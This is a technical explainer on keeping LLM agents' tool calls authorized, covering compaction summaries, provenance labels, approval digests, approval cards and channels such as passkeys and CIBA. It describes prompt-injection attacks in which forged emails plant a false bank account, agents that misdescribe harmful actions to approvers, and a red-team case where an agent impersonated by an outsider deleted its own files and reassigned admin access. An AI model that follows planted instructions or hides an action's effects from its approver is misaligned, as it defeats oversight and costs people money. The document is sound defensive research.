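Some security tools work out from the user's request which calls an agent may make, and block all others. Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, can mislead these tools because Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, add the summary to the conversation as a user message. Text from an email that is carried into the summary can then look like part of the user's request. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that the summary was added as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded.

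The researchers tested the effect on Progent, one of these tools. Progent normally sets its rules once per session. Agents then completed only 12% of second tasks, so the researchers had it set new rules for each request, which raised the figure to 68%. In one test, the user had named a payee, and a planted notice gave a different account as plain data. Progent's rules allowed payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases when it used the summary, but never when it used only the user's own words.

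The best models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious in their summaries, but rarely did so for a false account number. Fei and colleagues prove that this problem has no complete solution for a checker that reads only text:

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

*p*_L is the probability that the checker permits an account when a genuine supplier wrote the notice, and *p*_A is the same probability when an attacker wrote it. TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If the attacker copies the form and wording of real notices, the distance is 0, and the checker will accept forged notices as often as genuine ones, however good the model is.

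### Keeping the user's words outside the summary

The researchers give the agent and the security tool different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the security tool receives only the user's messages. The program adds a MAC tag to each message when it arrives and copies the messages unchanged at every compaction. It also checks their order and number, so nobody can leave out a later message such as "cancel that payment". If any check fails, the security tool permits no calls. In 40 attacked test episodes, none of the attacker's actions succeeded.

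An attacker who damages the record can still stop the agent from working, so someone has to be available to restart it. This method also can't verify a value that comes from a document rather than from the user. If the company's instruction is "pay the approved invoices", the user's messages contain no account number for the tool to check.

The agent also needs the limits the user set. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read only the user's messages and copy any limits into a separate list, which the program adds after each summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of limits. With it, a model chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of two-option questions, compared with about 54% without it, little better than guessing. Building the list took 0.03 to 12.93 seconds for a conversation of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

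The list still misses some limits, and a model may ignore those it contains. Any limit that could cost the company money if broken therefore belongs in the program's code. If the program checks that Keller has approved the $4,200 payment before it calls `pay_invoice`, the rule still applies even when a summary leaves it out.

### Deciding what an email may set

No reader can reliably recognize a forged notice, so it is safer to limit what any email can change. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a design for this, called CXI, that labels information by source and checks the labels just before a call takes effect. Emails, web pages and most tool results are labeled "writable" because outsiders can influence them. The company's policies, approvals and certain records count as trusted.

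The developer then marks each argument that affects what a call does as protected. Writable text can't set a protected argument unless trusted code has checked the value and released it for that argument alone. Any other text from outside can go only into a field for quotations, where it has no authority. For the invoice agent, the rules might be:

| Argument of `pay_invoice` | Where its value may come from |
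|---|---|
| Vendor | The purchase order |
| Invoice number | The invoice, if the accounts show it as received and unpaid |
| Amount | The invoice, if the purchase order allows it |
| Bank account | The vendor database only |
| Note to the approver | Any source, as quoted text |

Suppose the model believes Thursday's email and proposes a payment to the account ending in 8836:

1. The program has labeled the email as writable since it arrived.
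2. The label passes to any summary, plan or memory entry that the email may have influenced. A note reading "Harlow Print's new account" therefore has the same label as the email.
3. Before Keller receives a request, the program checks each argument of the proposed call. It finds that the account number came from writable text, and refuses the call.
4. The program sends the email to the accounts department as a quotation. An employee phones Harlow Print on a number already on file.
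5. If the change is genuine, the employee updates the vendor database, and the agent can propose the payment again with the new account.

The labels have to track influence as well as copied text. Harlow Print might have two accounts in the vendor database, and the email might lead the model to choose the older one. CXI then rejects the account number because the email influenced the choice, even though the number comes from a trusted record. The simplest way to avoid this is to have ordinary code look up the supplier's current account without using the model.

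When a model runs on another company's servers, the developer can't observe what influenced its output. In that case, CXI uses one step to read the documents and extract facts, and a separate step to fill in the protected arguments. The second step sees only trusted data and released values.

CXI also checks the exact effect of commands and code changes, and ties all its permissions to one exact action.

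### How well the design worked

Checking only the format of a call let an unauthorized action through in all 192 test cases, whereas CXI blocked every unauthorized action and still allowed every legitimate one. In 400 coding tasks, CXI let no unauthorized argument, effect or call through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the model's output had the wrong format, 61 because nothing had authorized the proposed change, and 35 because an authorized change didn't complete the task.

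Santos-Grueiro found no unauthorized actions partly because the tests count an action as unauthorized if it breaks the policy that CXI enforces. The tests show that the program follows its policy, but a developer could still write a bad policy. The evidence on memory is also thin. Of the 100 workflows used to check that legitimate work could continue, only 8 involved memory.

Most of the work is in writing the policy. The evaluation covered 24 kinds of action with 149 arguments, of which 85 were protected, and needed 141 tests of the code that checks values. A review of the policies produced 18 findings, including approvals accepted as ordinary text. With hosted models, requests took about 9 to 15 seconds, which is reasonable for an invoice but slow for a live conversation. CXI protects only calls that go through it, so an agent that could reach the bank some other way would avoid every check.

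Restrictions on arguments can't prevent every bad decision. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of a paper whose text praises itself and so gets a better review from an agent. They propose that an agent's decision *J* on a request *q* and data *d* should stay the same when someone adds irrelevant text *δ*:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

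None of the defenses they examined guarantees this. A sentence in an invoice praising the supplier's record might make the agent less careful when it compares the goods delivered with the goods billed. The payment would then go to the right account for an amount the purchase order allows, even though half the order never arrived. To catch such cases, Keller needs to see the delivery record as well as the agent's opinion of it.

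### Comparing memory and plan on Monday

The program can freeze the memory to keep out text that arrives during the wait. It records the version of the shared store the agent was using on Friday and lets the resumed run read only that version. This stops Saturday's false entry from reaching the run, but it also hides useful updates, such as a colleague's note that the company is disputing the invoice. The store also has to keep old versions. Anything planted before Friday stays in the frozen copy.

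None of the experiments above tested a frozen memory over a long wait. CXI refuses memory entries that are out of date or have no source label, so a frozen entry shouldn't set a protected argument either. The agent can use the entry as background, such as how the supplier likes to receive letters, while the program looks up the bank account in the vendor database.

Before the resumed run takes any action, the program can make three comparisons:

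1. **User limits.** Check that every limit from Friday is still in the separate list, in the user's own words. If one is missing, stop.
2. **Memory.** List the entries about Harlow Print or this invoice that someone has added, changed or deleted since Friday at 17:00, with the source of each. Show changes by employees to the person handling the run. Keep entries that came from emails or web pages out of the run until someone has reviewed them.
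3. **Plan.** Have the model write out the remaining steps without executing any, and compare them with Friday's plan. If a new step would have an effect outside the run, stop unless a user's message or a trusted record explains it.

The program should compare plans by their tools and arguments, because a model may describe the same step in different words. Limiting the memory comparison to this supplier and invoice keeps the list short, but it can miss a general entry such as "all suppliers have moved to a new payment service". The program should also list new entries that apply to every supplier.

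Developers can test these checks by putting a false account number, ending in 8836, in a test email. They should write it once as an instruction to the agent and once as an ordinary notice, because a model that catches the instruction may miss the notice. They should repeat both tests with a second run that reads the email and saves it to memory during the pause. In all four tests, the false number should appear only as quoted text in a warning to the accounts department.

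## Tying an approval to one exact action

Keller's "yes" must apply only to the pending call, even when every value in that call comes from a trusted source. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval that protects an agent's action. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action the program executes. To meet the second condition, the program needs a complete record of the proposed action, which it uses to describe the payment to Keller, store her decision and check the payment on Monday.

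### Approvals that are too loose

If the program records only that Keller approved run 8802, her approval applies to whatever call the saved state contains on Monday, because the record doesn't include an account.

Recording that she approved `pay_invoice` is not much better. A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, points out that an agent authorized to make one payment can attempt a second, and that a general tool, such as one for web requests, can have effects that aren't clear from its name.

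A call identifier shows only which call Keller answered. The framework labels the proposed call `call_5`, and her answer refers to `call_5`. If the arguments stored under `call_5` change, the identifier stays the same and her approval still matches. A one-time code has the same weakness unless it depends on the details of the payment.

### The precedent in European payment rules

European banks already have to tie authentication codes to payment details. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payment provider that asks a customer to authenticate a remote payment must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the information on the customer's screen from alteration until the customer has used the code. The regulation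 calls this dynamic linking. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has clarified that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. This doesn't determine how much each payee gets, so if Keller approves ten invoices at once, the agent's record should list each payment separately.

Keller's company can't rely on its bank to ask her, because the regulation lets providers skip this kind of authentication for dedicated corporate payment processes that the authorities consider equally secure. The company's own program therefore has to link the approval to the payment. For other actions, the program has to link the approval to more than an amount and a payee, such as an email's text, attachments and any hidden recipients.

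### An action descriptor for the invoice

An action descriptor is a complete, standardized record of the proposed action. For the invoice, it might contain:

| Field | Value on Friday | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record type | Action approval, version 1 | Another kind of record could pass for an approval |
| Tenant, run and call | 31, 8802, `call_5` | The approval could match another customer's payment or a later request |
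| Tool and version | `pay_invoice`, version 3 | A new version could read the same values differently |
| Target | The live payment service | An approval from a test could release real money |
| Arguments | Harlow Print, invoice 2291, 420,000 cents, US dollars, full account number | The program could pay a different amount or account |
| Requester | The invoice agent | Another agent could use the approval |
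| Approval policy | Version 12 | The approval could satisfy a newer, stricter rule |
| Expiry | Tuesday at 17:00 | The approval could stay valid indefinitely |

Toraman (2026) warns in *The NOA Action Digest* that a digest of the arguments alone doesn't cover the whole authorization and may repeat when a program retries. For example, two monthly payments of the same fee might have identical arguments, so October's approval would match November's payment. Including both the call identifier and the arguments in the descriptor prevents this, though the identifier isn't enough by itself.

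The descriptor should have a fixed list of fields. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a separate program between the agent and its tools, that refuses unknown arguments and allows at most one amount and one currency per call. Without these checks, an extra field could change the payment even though the familiar fields look right.

The agent's own explanation doesn't belong in the descriptor, because it isn't part of the action. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an internet standards proposal, allows the agent's reason in a separate part of the record that the approver signs. An auditor can then see what the agent told the approver, but the program never treats it as evidence that the payment is safe.

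### From the descriptor to a digest

The program computes the digest *h* from the descriptor Δ in two steps:

*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and JCS is a method for putting JSON data into canonical form. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, set the following rules:

- Remove all spaces and line breaks between items.
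- Sort the field names, including those in nested objects, but keep lists in their original order.
- Write every number in one fixed way, so that 4200, 4200.00 and 4.2e3 all become 4200.
- Leave the characters in text values unchanged, apart from a fixed way of writing control characters, quotation marks and backslashes.
- Encode the result as UTF-8, the most common encoding for text.

The invoice's descriptor then looks like this, without the line breaks added here for readability:

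```
{"arguments":{"account":"602177350417","amount_cents":420000,
"currency":"USD","invoice":"2291","vendor":"Harlow Print"},
"call":"call_5","expires":"2026-11-10T17:00:00Z",
"policy":"12","record":"action-approval-1",
"requester":"invoice-agent","run":"8802",
"target":"payments-live","tenant":"31",
"tool":"pay_invoice","tool_version":"3"}
```

The account number is in quotation marks because JCS treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every large whole number. If the program stored account numbers as numbers, 9007199254740993 would become 9007199254740992, and two different accounts would produce the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such values as text.

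Text can cause the opposite problem. Unicode has two ways to encode some accented letters, and JCS doesn't convert one into the other, so a supplier's name could look the same on screen but produce two different digests. This only leads to an unnecessary refusal, whereas the rounding error could let money go to the wrong account.

JCS also treats differently written values as different even when they mean the same thing, such as an account number with and without spaces, so the program has to standardize values first. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, includes a step that gives equivalent actions identical records, whichever framework they came from. The gateway from *Approve What, Exactly?* lower-cases email addresses and turns file paths into full paths. The program must then carry out the action with the standardized values. If it hashed one version and sent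 another to the bank, the digest wouldn't match the payment the bank received.

Different programming languages may also format the same number differently. Kodathala and colleagues examined Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and found that three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in a checker written in another language. Such a mismatch blocks the action, so it is inconvenient but not dangerous. Expressing amounts in whole cents avoids it.

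Finally, the digest of an approval shouldn't be interchangeable with the digest of another record. Toraman adds a fixed label before the final hash. IETF's *CAID* (2026), another draft, requires the checking program to confirm the action type inside the record instead of adding a label. The invoice's descriptor uses *CAID*'s method, so the program must check the `record` and `tool` fields as well as the digest.

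### A card made from the same record

Keller can't read a digest, so she needs a card that describes the payment. The card should come from the stored descriptor and not from the agent's description. Schrock makes this a requirement for the software that the approver uses to sign. Keller's card might look like this:

| On the card | Source |
|---|---|
| **Pay $4,200.00 to Harlow Print** | Descriptor |
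| To account 6021 7735 0417 | Descriptor |
| For invoice 2291 | Descriptor |
| Requested by the invoice agent; expires Tuesday at 17:00 | Descriptor |
| "Routine payment, matches the purchase order." | Written by the agent, not verified |

The card gives the full account number because two accounts can end in the same four digits. Different actions should never produce the same card. Kodathala and colleagues found cases where nothing prevented this. In a sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the payee's name came from the merchant, while the payment depended on a separate identifier, so two payees could look the same. In a test of MCP's confirmation forms, a payment of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, because the server's message didn't have to include the amount or the account.

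Their gateway's card puts every recipient in the title, makes invisible characters visible and marks shortened values. It keeps argument names chosen by the agent separate from its own labels, so an argument named "Verified" can't look like a confirmation. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box, with a warning that the explanation may be false.

For security work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly advises developers to show the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. The guide's general code example prints only the tool's name and then approves the call automatically. A developer who adapts it needs to print the arguments too and let the reviewer decide.

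### Comparing again just before the payment

The descriptor protects the payment only if the program checks it at the last moment:

1. On Friday, the program stores the canonical descriptor and its digest where the agent can't change them.
2. It makes Keller's card from that stored descriptor.
3. When she answers, it stores her decision together with the digest, and protects both with a signature or MAC tag.
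4. On Monday, it builds a new descriptor from the call it is about to execute and the current tool and policy versions. The request's expiry comes from Friday's record.
5. It computes the new digest and compares it with the approved one. If they match, it sends the bank the values from the approved descriptor.

If the account in the saved call now ends in 8836, the digest in step 5 doesn't match and the program refuses the payment. A digest shows only that something has changed, so the program should also compare the two descriptors field by field and log the difference: "Refused. The approved account ends in 0417; the proposed account ends in 8836." It shouldn't offer to continue anyway. Anyone who wants to pay the second account needs a new request.

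The same comparison gives these results for other changes:

| Monday's call | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same values in a different order | Matches | Continue to the remaining checks |
| The amount is $4,200.01 | Differs | Refuse |
| The same payment, proposed by run 8803 | Differs | Refuse |
| A new version of `pay_invoice` | Differs | Refuse and ask again |
| The same call, but Harlow Print has changed banks | Matches | A separate check of the vendor database has to catch this |

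The comparison must come after any code that can change the arguments. It also belongs in the function that makes the payment, so that every route to the payment passes through it. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a design record from an open-source web publishing project, describes a case where developers put the check elsewhere. One approval screen compared a digest of what the reviewer had seen, but a second screen that led to the same resume function received no digest.

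### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined whether existing runtimes (the software that executes agents) keep an approval tied to its action. They wrote a test for each of nine runtimes, replacing the model with a stand-in so that the model's answers couldn't affect the results. They reviewed a tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code.

The researchers asked who could change the arguments after an approval. They didn't count deliberate edits by the approver as a fault. A runtime passed if neither a caller of its resume function nor someone with write access to its state store could change what it executed. It passed partly if only the caller was unable to do so. CrewAI and AutoGen each had two approval features, listed in separate rows, for 12 rows in all. The researchers could measure this property in eight rows. Three kept the approval tied to the action, one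 did so partly, and four did not.

| Runtime and version | Tied to the action? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Yes | Rejects a resumed run if the arguments under a call identifier have changed |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, code approval | Yes | Executes exactly the code that the approver accepted |
| MCP Python toolkit 2.3.0 | Yes | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partly | Rejected all five mismatched answers, but doesn't detect a change in the session store |
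| LangGraph 1.2.15 | No | Executes the arguments in the saved state when it resumes |
| Agno 3.1.3 | No | Executes the arguments in the saved state when it resumes |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | No | Executes the arguments in a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before a tool call | No | Lets later code change arguments that an earlier check approved |

The researchers rated CrewAI's fault as low in severity. MCP's toolkit passed and prevents a client from changing the arguments, but the approver may never have seen those arguments, as its confirmation forms show. OpenAI's also passed, but its saved file still needs a tag because the file also contains the approval decisions.

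An earlier public report had listed the fault in Agno as affecting versions up to 3.0.9. The researchers repeated their test on versions 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3 and found the fault in all three.

The audit covers only each runtime's documented approval feature, and developers can build more with it. In LangGraph, for example, they can store the descriptor separately and compare digests in the `pay` step. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. By their reading, none of the runtimes produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify, and in most, the developer designs the card.

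Microsoft's toolkit, which wasn't part of this audit, shows that stronger protection is practical. It uses a digest that covers the whole action, and it rejected a call whose arguments had changed after approval.

### The reference gateway and its proof

To measure what each protection contributes, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up, or ASU. It works on a separate computer from the agent:

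1. The agent sends a proposed call to the gateway, which builds the descriptor and decides whether the call needs approval.
2. If it does, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the request.
3. The user opens the card on a phone, directly from the gateway. If the user approves, the phone signs a value that depends on the digest.
4. The agent repeats its request with the identifier, and the gateway executes the stored descriptor. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

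The value that the phone signs is:

*c* = *H*(JCS({tag, *h*, id, *n*, *g*}))

Here *H* is SHA-256, the tag identifies the type of record, *h* is the descriptor's digest and id identifies the approval request. The random number *n* makes each request different, and *g* is the digest of any standing permission that the user grants at the same time. The values are in named fields, as in the checkpoint's tag, so that they can't be confused with one another.

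The researchers checked a model of this design with Tamarin, a program that proves security properties or finds attacks that break them. The proof covers any number of sessions and an agent that may behave as maliciously as possible. Its main result, that the gateway executes only actions the user approved, depends on three assumptions:

| Assumption | For the invoice | What can happen if it fails |
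|---|---|---|
| The person decides from the trusted part of the card | Keller reads the amount and account instead of relying on the agent's explanation | She approves a payment that differs from the one the agent described |
| Only the owner of a device can register the first key | Keller registers her own phone | The agent registers a key in her name and approves its own calls |
| The approval page is honest | The page shows the payment that her phone is about to sign | She sees one payment and signs another |

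When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found the corresponding attack. If only the first assumption fails, the phone's signature is still valid and is for the real payment. A valid signature therefore proves which action the device signed, but not that Keller understood it. The proof covers a simplified model, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in the gateway's 5,600 lines of code.

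### How much a trusted card helps

No people took part in the tests of ASU. The researchers used simulated approvers, which follow fixed rules, and language models.

The largest simulation used 609 cases from AgentDojo, a collection of tests for planted instructions. In each case, an agent tried to perform a harmful action while claiming to do what the user had asked. When the approver saw only the agent's description, the attack succeeded in 54% of cases. With a card made from the actual call, it succeeded in 3%, and all of those successes involved actions that the policy allowed without approval.

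This simulated approver compared every detail with the user's task, and the researchers call it an upper bound. A second simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Attacks on that approver succeeded at a rate of 0.54 with or without the trusted card. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the rate to 0.05. The safest card for Keller may therefore have no explanation, though she would lose any useful context in it.

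Leaving out arguments can also let more attacks through. In a test with a simulated approver who read only the main fields and sometimes missed a difference, a card that showed just the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The agent described its actions honestly, but the shorter card left out details such as an email's text or an extra recipient.

The researchers then asked 15 language models from nine companies to judge 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. In one example, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss and a hidden copy to someone else. All 15 models approved the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, and refused the card, which listed both recipients.

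The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test: the researchers had used dummy text such as "report placeholder" in place of real messages, and 88 of the 103 refusals mentioned it. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The models would still have caught 92% of the attacks if every refusal of a harmful request that mentioned the dummy text had been counted as a failure.

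These results show that the agent's description often leaves out information an approver needs, but they don't show how often Keller would notice a wrong account number on a busy Monday morning.

### Edits and standing approvals

Keller may change the payment instead of refusing it, for example from $4,200 to $4,000 because part of the order arrived damaged. The program should treat her edit as a new proposal. It builds a new descriptor, repeats the checks against the purchase order, shows her the new card and records her decision on the new digest. It should also stop accepting answers to the old request and add the change to the agent's conversation. Otherwise the agent may write to Harlow Print that $4,200 is on its way.

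Some fields on the card shouldn't be editable. If Keller could type in a new account number, she could bypass the rule that account numbers come only from the vendor database.

Approvers who see the same request every week may also want to allow similar ones in advance. European payment rules permit this within limits. A customer must authenticate to create or change a list of trusted payees, and the provider may then skip authentication for payments to anyone on it. The rules treat a series of payments with the same amount and payee similarly. In both cases, the person approves the standing permission before anyone uses it.

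ASU applies this idea to agents. If the user ticks "allow similar", the gateway builds a grant from the approved descriptor. Every argument must stay the same unless the grant explicitly lets it vary. Only amounts and free text can vary, amounts up to a limit and text up to a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The grant applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. The user's signature covers all of these limits.

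For small bills from Harlow Print, Keller might allow up to three payments to the account ending in 0417 until the end of the month, each at most $500 and together at most $1,200. The $4,200 invoice and a $50 payment to a new account would both still need her approval. Because ASU's grants end with the session, a grant that covers several invoice runs would need a different scope, and the card should state it.

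A total limit is necessary because many small payments can add up to a large one. By default, ASU requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, even if a grant would otherwise cover the next payment. Google's payment protocol also supports budgets, but a budget limits the running total only if the developer's program stores and adds up earlier payments.

Standing grants can make misuse less or more likely, depending on how carefully the approver reads. In a simulated test, an agent tried to use permission for one recipient to reach another. When the approver usually read the main fields, offering a grant cut the agent's success rate from 0.20 to zero, because the gateway itself checked the recipient. When the approver often approved without reading, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless approval also covered later actions. Grants are therefore best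 for frequent, low-value payments where the company can afford to lose the full total.

### Effects that a command doesn't name

A digest can confirm that a command's text is unchanged, but the command can still have effects that the approval didn't cover. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) reports tests in which a coding agent ran exactly the approved command to record its changes. In 9 of 20 runs, a script already in the project added a file that the approval didn't cover, with no attacker involved.

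Santos-Grueiro therefore treats shell commands, code changes and database queries as values that need their own authorization. Before execution, trusted code works out what each one would do in the current state of the system. The approval covers that effect, which the system ties to the same record as the tool and arguments. For a code change, the description of the effect could include a digest of every file in the version the agent wants to publish. If a script then added another file, the digest would no longer match.

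This works only if trusted code can predict the effect, which is difficult for a general shell command. A narrow tool is easier to check. For example, `pay_invoice` should make one payment and do nothing else. If it also emails a receipt to Harlow Print, the descriptor and card should list the email as a second effect.

### When a permitted action completes a forbidden sequence

Approving each action separately can also miss a problem that develops over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the file contains the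 data the user said not to send.

Their Cumulative Consent Ledger records what the agent does and tracks where each file came from. When the agent creates a file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the ledger assumes that the new file may contain material from all of them:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Before the agent sends a file, the system compares the file's sources, *L*, with the user's original rule. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or, if part of the record is missing, unknown. The approver sees the rule in the user's own words, the exact action, and a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events that support it.

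The researchers tested this display with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests. Half the requests were unsafe, and in two-thirds of those the problem was visible only from earlier steps.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
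| Exact arguments, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts in the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unlike the tests of ASU, this study measured real people's decisions. Volunteers who saw only the exact arguments still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests, so a card like Keller's may also need information about earlier steps. Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether the ledger helps more than a full log. After adjustment, the ledger did 7.9 percentage points better, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the two did equally badly, with volunteers approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each case.

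The evidence for automatic blocking is stronger. In a separate test without human approvers, the researchers used the same records to block actions classified as violations or unknown. The share of attacked runs with an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for another. Each agent completed 4 fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But these tests used small models and assumed complete records. When some records were missing, the system found only 63.8% of violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every unknown action reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%.

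When the invoice agent emails Harlow Print after the payment, it could attach its spreadsheet of open bills and reveal what the company owes other suppliers. The descriptor for that email should therefore include a digest of the attachment and a list of its sources, taken from the program's own records. Keller's card could then show that the spreadsheet contains data about other suppliers. If the company forbids sharing such data, the program should block the email without asking her.

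## Reaching the approver and accepting the answer

The program must now send the exact card for the $4,200 payment to Keller, who has gone home. Her answer must come back through a channel that the agent can't use to answer for her, which rules out some common ones.

### Five ways to answer

| Channel | Who could produce a "yes" | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the agent's chat | Anyone who can post there, possibly including the agent | An account with some display name wrote "yes" |
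| Emailed link that answers when opened | Any person or program that has the link | Something opened the link |
| Button in a messaging app | Anyone using Keller's account | Which account pressed the button, if the program verifies that the message came from the app's servers |
| Web console with a login | Anyone using Keller's login or open session, including an agent that controls her browser | Which account answered, and when it last signed in |
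| Passkey on her phone | Anyone who can unlock the phone | A signature on this request that an auditor can verify |

Chat is the weakest channel. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study by Shapira and colleagues. In one case, an outsider changed a Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent took the outsider for its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In another case, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the outsider who had requested it. A one-time code doesn't help if Keller types it into the same chat, because the agent can read it there.

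A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys created for one website. The private key stays on Keller's phone. When she approves a payment, the website sends a value to sign, she unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone returns a signature. The company must also control who registers the first passkey in her name. ASU, the researchers' gateway, accepts a first passkey only with a one-time token sent to the person outside the agent's channels.

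A second device may not always be necessary. The researchers also tested a trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. It performed as well as ASU in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed only because ASU offered standing grants. But no test included an attacker who controlled the computer's display. A phone is therefore most useful when the agent's computer might be compromised, or when the company may later have to prove who approved a payment. For the invoice, a web console with a fresh login is a reasonable minimum if the agent can't reach Keller's browser.

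### An emailed link and its task token

A callback credential is a secret that lets an outside system report the result of a waiting step. In Step Functions, Amazon's service for running workflows, it is called a task token. AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* shows how an approval by email works:

1. The workflow reaches the approval step, pauses and passes a task token for that step to a function.
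2. The function emails the approver two links, "Approve" and "Reject", which both contain the token.
3. When someone opens a link, a second function receives the token and the chosen action.
4. This function calls `SendTaskSuccess` with the token and a message that records the choice.
5. The workflow resumes and follows the branch for that message.

The function makes the same call for a rejection, because the step has succeeded in getting an answer. A workflow that checked only whether the step had succeeded would treat Keller's rejection as an approval.

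AWS's *SendTaskSuccess* request has fields for the token and the output, but none for the approver's name. The tutorial's code instead records the email address that the developer entered during setup, no matter who opened the link. The link requires no login, and the email gives the workflow's name but no details of the action. The functions also write the token to their logs, where anyone with access could find it while the request is open. The tutorial is only a demonstration, and its workflow does nothing after the answer, but a workflow that makes a payment needs stronger checks.

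Opening a link must never count as approval, because software opens links too. Email filters often visit links to look for malware, and messaging apps fetch pages to build previews. A filter that opened both of the tutorial's links would answer the request before Keller had seen it, and the answer would depend on which link it opened first.

A safer design for the invoice works like this:

1. The program keeps the task token on the server and puts only a request number in the link. cloudonaut's *AWS Step Functions* describes a similar arrangement for callbacks from GitHub, in which a function looks up the token in a database when the callback arrives.
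2. Keller opens the link, signs in and sees the card. The request is still pending.
3. She presses "Approve". Her browser sends a separate request with a one-time value from that page, so that another website can't submit the form in her name.
4. The server checks that she may approve this payment and that the request is still open. It records her decision and only then uses the token.

Developers can test the second step by having a script open every link in the notice without signing in. The request should still be pending afterwards.

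### Asking through the company's sign-in service

Many companies already have a service that employees use to sign in, and some of these services can ask a person to confirm something by phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out a standard for this, known as CIBA. For the invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The program proves its own identity to the sign-in service and asks for Keller's authorization. It must include exactly one hint about who she is, such as her email address. It can add a short message and a preferred time limit.
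2. The service validates the request and returns an identifier, `auth_req_id`, that is too long to guess, along with the number of seconds until it expires.
3. The service contacts Keller's phone, confirms her identity and asks for her decision.
4. The program gets the result in one of three ways. In poll mode, it asks repeatedly. In ping mode, the service sends it the identifier when a result is ready, and the program then asks for the result. In push mode, the service sends the result directly.
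5. If Keller approves, the program receives an access token and an identity token that shows who she is. In poll and ping modes, the identifier stops working once the program has collected them. If she refuses, the program receives the error `access_denied`, and if time runs out, `expired_token`.

A stolen identifier isn't enough to collect the result, because the service must also authenticate the program and check that it issued the identifier to that program. Ping mode suits a weekend wait best because polling every five seconds, the default minimum interval, would take about 46,000 requests over 64 hours. A ping also contains no decision, so a forged one can't approve anything.

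The identifier in the standard's example expires after 120 seconds. The program can request a longer expiry time, but the service doesn't have to grant it. If the service doesn't allow a request to stay open all weekend, the program can send an ordinary notice on Friday and start the CIBA request when Keller opens the card on Monday.

CIBA also doesn't tie Keller's answer to the full payment. The optional message is usually a short code shown on two screens for the user to match, with little room for a payee, an account and an amount. Kodathala and colleagues note that even with an extension for detailed requests, the requesting program supplies the details, and the result is a token that works for whoever holds it rather than her signature on those details. The program therefore has to show her the card and store the payment's digest with the `auth_req_id`.

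To prevent unwanted prompts, a service can require a secret user code with each request. Fernandez and colleagues forbid the program to store this code, so Keller would have to enter it every time the agent needed an approval. The code is therefore a poor fit for an agent that works while she is away.

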